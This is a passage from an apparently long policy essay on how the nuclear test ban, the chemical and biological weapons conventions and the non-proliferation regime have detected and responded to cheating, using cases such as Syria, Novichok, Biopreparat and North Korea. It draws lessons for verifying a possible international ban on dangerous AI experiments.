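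Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. Few images were available and the site is large, so this is weak evidence that nothing happened. They also searched several earthquake databases and found no event at the site. They call the public evidence inconclusive and say American intelligence may have more, but Yeaw wouldn't say whether it did.

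It isn't certain what would count as a violation, because the treaty bans any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. The United States says it forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Liang says all the negotiators understood the ban this way, but Rodgers and Bermudez say states have never agreed on a definition. China could have set off a small reaction by accident during a safety experiment, as the United States did in the 1950s.

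If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have demanded an explanation and asked for an inspection. That would probably have helped in the summer of 2020, but much less in 2026, because the radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months. Even a central authority would have found the delay hard to overcome, unless it already had people or instruments at the site.

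How much the dispute matters depends on what a state can learn from tests below the detection limit. The National Academies thought tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and tests of up to 1,000 tonnes could improve some more advanced designs. Such gains would be useful to China but would not let it defeat the United States, so the United States can tolerate some doubt. A hidden AI experiment just below the detection limit might matter much more.

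The United States has since tried to lower the detection limit. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear explosion. It surrounded the explosives with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for tracer gases. The United States can run such tests without anyone's permission and without breaking the ban, but China has little reason to trust the evidence they produce.

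It would be better if the United States and China agreed to let each other visit their nuclear sites. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that China had proposed such visits earlier in the year. The Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), though China still refused to discuss limits on its growing arsenal. Such visits wouldn't settle what happened in 2020, but they might make the next false alarm less dangerous.

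### Will the moratorium last?

Since the treaty is not in force, the main restraint on the big powers is a voluntary moratorium. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996.

On 30 October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but it was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that he gave the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. Russia's defence minister responded by proposing preparations for nuclear tests and said that the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya could host one at short notice.

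Neither country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since then. In mid-November 2026, CTBTO head Robert Floyd was still warning that a new test could set off a "domino effect", according to Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026).

So far, the response to suspected cheating looks more like the patient handling of the Krasnoyarsk radar than the game in which one suspected breach ends cooperation for ever. The United States has publicly accused both Russia and China of cheating but has not resumed explosive testing, partly because it would probably lose by doing so. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has 1,054 past tests to learn from and China has 45, so Chinese scientists would learn more from each new test than American scientists would. Fear of this response restrains the United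 States even though there is no authority above it.

### Did they simply stop needing to test?

A less flattering explanation is that the great powers gave up testing once they had little to gain from it. The United States now maintains its weapons with supercomputer simulations and subcritical experiments, which blast small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction. France and China finished a last series of tests before they signed the 1996 treaty. Even in the 1970s, the superpowers tested their big warheads before accepting a limit on the size of tests.

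This explanation fits the timing well but can't account for everything, because in both the United States and the Soviet Union people outside the weapons programmes stopped tests that insiders still wanted. In July 1992 President George H. W. Bush still planned up to six tests a year for safety and reliability. Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn and allowed at most 15 more tests before a permanent halt, which would lapse if another country tested. In the Soviet Union, two tests leaked radioactive material in 1989 and set off a popular movement that helped to close the test site in Kazakhstan.

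China is the hardest case for the claim that nobody needed to test. It has relatively little test data, and the Pentagon estimates that its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2019 to around 600. It has good reasons to test new designs but has not done so openly in 30 years. Either the ban has restrained it, or it has learned what it needs from simulations and perhaps from secret explosions too small to identify. The public evidence is not enough to tell which. The ban may be worth having even if China has cheated, because a country that has to keep its tests tiny and hidden learns less than one that can test freely.

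The timing of the test bans makes them hard to copy. States accepted a complete ban after half a century and some 2,000 explosions, when the most experienced of them had good substitutes for testing. A ban on dangerous AI experiments would have to start while the leading developers still expect to learn a great deal from the next experiment. The monitoring network also can't stop a nuclear test, because the test is over before the first station records it. A training run lasts for weeks or months, so a coalition that detected one early could still try to interrupt it.

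## Have the bans on chemical and biological weapons held?

Making nerve gas or growing anthrax produces no signal like the shock waves of a nuclear test. A state can do either in a building that looks like an ordinary chemical plant or vaccine laboratory, and may also do lawful work there. In this respect, a ban on AI experiments would be more like the bans on these weapons than the bans on nuclear tests.

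Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which followed in 1993, has a permanent inspectorate. Neither treaty has a body that can force a state to comply.

### How the chemical ban works

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they already have. The treaty took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea never joined, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

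Many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaty therefore defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. Chlorine stored at a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a weapon when soldiers drop it from a helicopter. Unlike a fixed list, this definition covers poisons not yet invented, but it requires somebody to judge what a chemical is for.

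Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention starts with declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state must list its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It must also report every year on parts of its civilian industry, using three lists of chemicals. The first contains agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The third contains chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk, and states must declare only the plants that produce large amounts.

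The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors from The Hague to check the declarations. The inspectors watch states destroy their stockpiles and visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. A factory in Switzerland can expect these visits as much as a factory in Iran, so the visits mostly avoid causing the offense that the American consultants of 1946 expected from inspections.

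The treaty also penalises countries that stay out. Members may not trade chemicals on the first two lists with non-members, and they must get a written assurance about the final use before selling non-members chemicals on the third. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry lobbied in favour, partly because it stood to lose exports if the US stayed out. Barrett argued that treaties need penalties like this. This one is credible because nearly all the big producers are members, so members lose little business by applying it.

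If a member breaks the rules, the others can suspend its rights in the organisation, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Of these bodies, only the Security Council can give a state binding orders, and the great powers can veto them.

The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Eight states had declared stockpiles, according to India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC. On 7 July 2023, a plant in Kentucky destroyed an American rocket filled with sarin, the last munition in the stockpiles declared up to then.

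Russia and the United States, which owned more than nine-tenths of the total, both missed April 2012, the latest deadline the treaty allowed even with extensions. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other members complained and set new dates, but they did not punish either country. The delays fit the pattern Chayes and Chayes describe, since both governments were destroying their weapons in front of inspectors and had run into technical, financial and local political trouble. The ban required a lot of them, though perhaps less than the tonnage suggests, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, before the treaty existed.

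### The inspection nobody has requested

A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban, 22 of the 51 members of the equivalent council could block an inspection by declining to support it.

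The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours while the two sides argue about its boundary, so a cheating state might have five days to clean up. Inspectors can watch the exits during that time, which would make it hard to remove a large reactor vessel but wouldn't do much to stop the state from destroying papers. Once inspectors are inside, the host may cover equipment and switch off computers unrelated to the accusation.

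In almost 30 years, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, but never requested a challenge inspection there.

One reason is the risk that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is making weapons, and inspectors would find proof at half of all such sites. There is then a 60 per cent chance that they find nothing. If that happens, the government should still think it 67 per cent likely that the site is making weapons, but the accused state will announce that international inspectors have cleared it.

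An accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, which could expose a spy. The accused state can demand an inspection in return, perhaps of a military laboratory that the accuser would rather keep private. And each year that passes without a request will make the first one look more hostile. The right to demand an inspection still has some value as a deterrent, because a cheat can't be sure that nobody will use it, but a potential cheat has good reason to think the risk is low.

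OPCW members have preferred tools that don't require a formal accusation. For example, a state that thinks it has been attacked with chemical weapons can ask the OPCW to investigate on that state's own territory. Teams can set out for the site in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

### Syria joins, and cheats

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence figures in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels.

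Syria had not yet joined the treaty. The United States prepared to bomb it, and Russia, Assad's main foreign ally, helped arrange an alternative. Syria joined the treaty on 14 September and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan in resolution 2118, as Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026) recounts. The resolution provided for measures against Syria if it broke the agreement, but the Council would have to vote again to impose any, and Russia could veto them.

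At first the plan worked well. Foreign ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria during its civil war, and an American company destroyed the last 75 cylinders in Texas, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. Inspectors also verified that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed. A coalition had disarmed an unwilling state, though Assad was probably persuaded more by the American threat than by anything in the treaty.

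But Assad had not declared everything. From 2014, inspectors found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. By 2026 they had settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They knew early on that the declaration was probably false, but they could not prove what was missing or where it was.

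The attacks also continued. From 2014 onwards, Syrian forces dropped barrels of chlorine from helicopters. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had flown from. A year later, a chlorine attack killed dozens in Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites.

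*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the Western states that bombed Syria over the Douma attack should have requested a challenge inspection instead. It also questions the bombing of a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had seen no forbidden activity a few months earlier. An inspection would have tested Western claims about such sites, but it would not have punished anyone for Douma, and Syria had already shown that it could hide weapons from inspectors.

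There are few credible reports of chemical attacks in Syria after the 2018 strikes. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but by then he was also winning the war and had less need of gas.

### Getting around the veto

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the government for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia called the team's methods unsound and vetoed three proposals to extend its work between 24 October and 17 November 2017, so the team closed. Earlier that year, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria.

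Western governments then moved the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018, at a special conference that Britain called for, members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty and took over the Security Council's job.

In 2020 the OPCW's new investigators found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible for three chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights and its right to sit on the Council. The vote was 87 to 15, with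 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer.

The OPCW votes partly support both Baruch, who wanted no country to have a veto over punishing atomic violations, and the critics who thought the veto hardly mattered. Once Russia could no longer block a decision, the members could establish the facts and condemn Syria, which had some value. But *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Meijer, 2026) describes the only penalty they could impose as largely symbolic, and Assad kept his hidden weapons.

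### What Assad had hidden

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW now had reason to suspect more than 100 locations in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them and collected 19 samples. Soil-covered barrels contained chemical warfare agent. At another site, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could deal with them.

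That month the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, and some of the bombs matched those used in the 2017 attacks, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. At the Security Council, Britain's delegate called this further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organization had "long ago compromised itself" (UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026)).

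In June, Syria's new government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had seen destroyed since 2014. Its inspectors found more suspicious equipment in early November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). At the end of November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

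Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back only after doing everything the Council had demanded. In November 2025 the members relaxed this condition by letting the Council take account of progress. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). This seems sensible, because the penalty was aimed at a government that no longer existed and the inspectors needed its successor's help.

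The detection lag depends on what counts as detection. Inspectors had grounds for suspicion within about a year, but they found the bombs more than twelve years after the false declaration, and only because Assad had lost a war. A state with a secret AI project would need much less than twelve years. A body with the legal power to enter every building might have found the weapons sooner, but it would still have needed soldiers to get its inspectors through a civil war. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had such powers only because a coalition had just defeated Iraq.

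### Can the members punish Russia?

Syria was a weak state with a powerful friend. Russia can protect itself, with a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons of its own.

In September 2017, Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes, with OPCW inspectors watching. Less than six months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it.

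In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found another Novichok-type agent in his blood. He recovered in Germany, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Britain believes a chemical weapon killed him. In July 2026 it imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over his death and the Salisbury attack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

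Russia denies involvement in any of these cases. Its officials have said at various times that it has no Novichok programme, that Western laboratories could have made the poison, and that Western governments won't share their evidence.

The other members did respond. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. In 2019 the treaty's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichoks to the first list of chemicals. In 2021, 45 countries used a formal procedure to question Russia about Navalny, and Russia responded with its own questions. No member requested a challenge inspection, which would have been a poor way to find the few grams of liquid an assassin needs.

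The charges over Ukraine involve far more incidents. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches. Police may use tear gas, but the treaty forbids it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers attacked with gas can't tell which gas it is and may retaliate with something worse. The OPCW has found tear gas in several sets of samples that Ukraine collected at the front. It hasn't said who used it, because Ukraine asked only for technical help and the organisation has the power to name perpetrators only in Syria.

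Russia has accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons, which Ukraine denies. In November 2026, Azar Dzhioev, Russia's deputy representative at the OPCW, said that Russia's accusers had no convincing evidence and were falsifying facts, according to Life.ru's *Россия обвинила ряд стран в фальсификации фактов в ОЗХО* (2026).

Russia has also lost the Executive Council seat it had held since the organisation began. In November 2023 it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed, according to TASS's *Russia voted off OPCW Executive Council*, which also reports a Russian minister's complaint that the United States and its allies were trying to force Russia out. Lithuania took a seat instead and used it to press for action over Ukraine, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Lithuania’s OPCW Executive Council membership* (2026). Russia has not regained a seat in any election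 since. In November 2026 Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

Governments can punish a suspected cheat by voting against it in an election without proving anything or spending money, but the punishment is very light. Russia remains a full member of the treaty and can vote in its annual conference. If the charges over Ukraine are true, neither the lost seat nor the sanctions have stopped the attacks. Russia was already under far heavier sanctions for the invasion itself, so its rivals had few economic penalties left to threaten.

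As far as anyone knows, Russia has not used nerve agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The treaty may be part of the reason, but Russia may also fear a stronger Western reaction or doubt that the weapons would help. The treaty's members have tolerated breaches that did not threaten their own survival, so the chemical cases offer little evidence about how they would react to a breach that might give Russia a decisive advantage.

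### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins for use as weapons, though they may keep them for medical, protective and other peaceful purposes. It has 189 members but no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Its support staff is a handful of officials in Geneva. Members have agreed to send in yearly reports about their laboratories, but many don't send them.

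The United States accepted a treaty without verification partly because it had already given up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when his advisers considered the weapons unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. On this view, the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating.

The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. It was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, along with Britain and the United States. Around 1973, soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat secretly worked with the military to develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height in the 1980s, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people in dozens of institutes and factories.

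Western intelligence agencies suspected a programme but badly underestimated it. They learned the truth in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Detection took about 16 years and came through a human source rather than a satellite. Stigler's calculation about leaks clearly worked poorly for a police state.

Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, rather than denouncing the Soviet Union publicly, because they wanted his help with other arms agreements and with ending the Cold War. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts were evasive. After the Soviet collapse, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. In September 1992 the three countries agreed to visit one another's sites,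 but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. The US government still believes that Russia has a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

One leak might have exposed the programme ten years earlier. An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter publicly in March 1980.

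Both explanations were possible, because people can catch anthrax by eating it or breathing it in. The two forms of the disease damage the body differently, but the KGB took away the hospital records and no foreign scientist could visit. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible. Soviet doctors came to the United States in 1988 to defend it, and many American scientists were impressed.

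Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team there to investigate. Two local pathologists had hidden their tissue samples and notes from the KGB, and these showed damage in the victims' chests, which suggested that they had inhaled spores. The team also found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres from the laboratory during the daytime in early April. Sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. The journal Science published the results in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

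The Americans were right about Sverdlovsk, but they were probably wrong in 1981 when they accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with a toxin weapon called "yellow rain". Meselson and others examined samples of the yellow spots and found that they were mostly pollen in the droppings of wild honeybees. The US government never withdrew the charge. Without inspectors or an agreed way to investigate, outsiders could not reliably tell the true accusation from the doubtful one and had to decide whether to trust Washington or Moscow.

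The treaty lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States did not use this procedure over Sverdlovsk. Russia became the first country to use it in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

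### Why it still has no inspectors

From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. By 2001 the draft ran to more than 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed.

The American government gave two main reasons. It thought the inspections were too weak to catch a determined cheat, because a laboratory that makes weapons can look just like one that makes vaccines. It also thought they could expose drug companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against germ attacks. Supporters of the protocol answered that even imperfect inspections make cheating riskier, and that the alternative was no inspections at all.

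Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security fits this dispute well, but the American position was also about specific research. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether a hostile state or terrorists could build one. American officials said this was lawful defensive research. Inspectors might have had trouble telling it from an early step towards a weapon, and other countries would certainly have asked about it.

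The members returned to the subject in 2022, setting up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including through verification, but the group has not produced an agreement. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the ban, but verification also depends on states agreeing to provide the data. When the working group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow scientific developments (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The task may also be getting larger. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for measures that cover threats to farming and equipment as well as the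 risks from AI.

### How much difference do inspectors make?

The history of the two bans suggests that a ban needs inspectors. The biological ban had none, and the Soviet Union ran a vast weapons programme for years while other governments argued over whether contaminated meat had caused an anthrax outbreak there. Under the chemical ban, Assad had to declare Syria's weapons, and his false declaration aroused suspicion almost at once because inspectors compared it with what they saw. Inspectors also confirmed that thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons no longer existed, which nobody could do for Soviet anthrax.

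The lack of inspectors doesn't explain all of the biological ban's troubles. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones, which is partly why the ban has no inspectors. An army that wants to use gas needs tonnes of it, plants to make it, and special shells or bombs to deliver it. A biological programme can keep a few frozen samples, grow what it needs later in the same tanks that make vaccines, and sterilise the tanks before anybody arrives. Biopreparat was big enough that routine visits might well have exposed it, but a small modern programme might go undetected through many visits.

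Limits on AI could resemble either the chemical or the biological weapons ban. A state could declare the data centres used for very large training runs, and inspectors could visit them regularly, as they do chemical plants. Automated AI research is more like biology, because a laboratory can switch quickly between lawful and forbidden work. Inspections designed for data centres may therefore not work for automated research.

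Both bans have also been easier to uphold than an AI ban would be. Modern armies can protect themselves against gas with masks and suits, and germs act slowly and may infect the side that releases them. Most governments probably keep these treaties, watched or not, because they don't want the weapons. The serious cheats were Syria's government, which was fighting rebels who had no masks, and the Soviet Union, which believed germs might help it in a world war. Many more governments and companies want advanced AI, so a coalition that banned the experiments would have to deter members with much more to gain by cheating.

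## What has limited the spread of nuclear weapons?

More than 30 governments have explored building nuclear weapons since 1945, and nine have them today. A nuclear weapon can protect a state from attack far better than nerve gas or anthrax can, so nuclear weapons are a harder test of whether a ban can work. In 1946, the American consultants predicted that inspections could not provide security while nations ran their own atomic plants. But states went on to build hundreds of their own reactors and relied on inspections.

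The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought the bomb would spread whatever they did. She also observes that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

### The bargain and the auditors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Five of them, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967. The treaty lets these five keep their weapons, but they must not help anyone else get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), nobody could force the five to give up their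 weapons or the others to give up the right to build them, so the rules had to serve the interests of both groups. Many of the countries without nuclear weapons could also do without them because a superpower protected them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. Its basic method is accounting. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors calculate

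material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

An ordinary power reactor is fairly easy to check for missing material because its fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, seal and film. A plant that separates plutonium from used fuel is much harder to check because the plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, they will be unsure about 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Cameras and more frequent measurements reduce the uncertainty but cannot eliminate it at a large plant.

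The consultants were therefore largely right about the most dangerous plants. They were too pessimistic overall because most countries with reactors buy their fuel abroad and never build such plants. They had also estimated that one enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, but the IAEA has covered the whole world with roughly that number.

For its first two decades under the treaty, the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. It began looking for undeclared activity after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from it. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. If inspectors find a breach, the agency can withdraw technical help and report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the state to stop.

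### Suppliers and superpowers

In 1974 India, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members agree on which goods to control and what conditions buyers must meet, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and the group cannot overrule them.

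The group works like a cartel that restricts sales instead of raising prices. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that cooperation among suppliers reduces the number of countries that can get what they need for a weapon, and that growing rivalry between the great powers makes this cooperation harder. Like other cartels, the group has had trouble with outsiders. In the 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and bought parts from European companies. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

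The superpowers also applied pressure directly. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon work towards a bomb by threatening to withdraw the aid and protection they depended on. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call off the test. South Africa did so, but went on to build six bombs in secret.

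In *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States (reviewed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019). On this view, sanctions should be most effective against friends of the United States, who have much to lose, and least effective against countries that already have few ties to it, such as North Korea.

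### How many nuclear states did people expect?

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After India's test, the CIA said that ten more countries had the potential and incentives to build nuclear weapons, according to Bunk, a history magazine. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build them. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The nine states with nuclear weapons today are the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

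A wrong forecast doesn't prove that the treaty worked. The forecasters may have counted countries that could build a bomb but didn't want one, and those countries would have been the most willing to sign. Downs and colleagues make the same objection to treating good compliance as proof that any treaty works. But South Korea and Taiwan show that some of the restraint required pressure, and several members, including Iraq and Libya, started secret programmes that failed. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons and later built them.

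The 1946 prediction was therefore too pessimistic, though inspectors deserve only part of the credit. Exporters also helped by refusing to sell the most dangerous equipment, and superpowers helped by being willing to threaten their own allies.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying four power reactors. It was supposed to agree to full inspections within about 18 months but didn't do so until 1992. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reconstructs what the inspectors then found.

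North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples of the residue in its laboratory. Plutonium-241, a form of plutonium in used fuel, slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so inspectors can date the operation by measuring how much has built up since. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after two years about 10. The samples showed that there had been three operations between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had separated 7 to 14 kilograms, perhaps enough for one or two bombs.

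Inspecting two waste sites could have settled the question. American satellite images had shown attempts to camouflage them, and North Korea refused to let inspectors in. The IAEA then demanded a "special inspection", its rarely used equivalent of a challenge inspection, and North Korea refused that too. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in April the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council.

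China opposed sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to comply. President Clinton's government considered bombing the plutonium plants but decided that a war would do too much damage. It negotiated instead, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil, two new power reactors and better relations with the United States. The IAEA monitored the freeze, but the deal restricted its inspectors to the frozen sites. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, the other way to make a bomb.

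The United States confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 withdrew from the treaty with immediate effect. Members must give three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of it in 1993.

In 2005, after talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons. It tested one on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA had reported the breach. North Korea closed its main reactor in 2007 under a further deal, but that deal collapsed in a dispute over verification. After more tests, the Council banned North Korea's coal exports and limited its oil imports. The sanctions hurt the economy but did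 not stop the weapons programme. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, complained that Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported.

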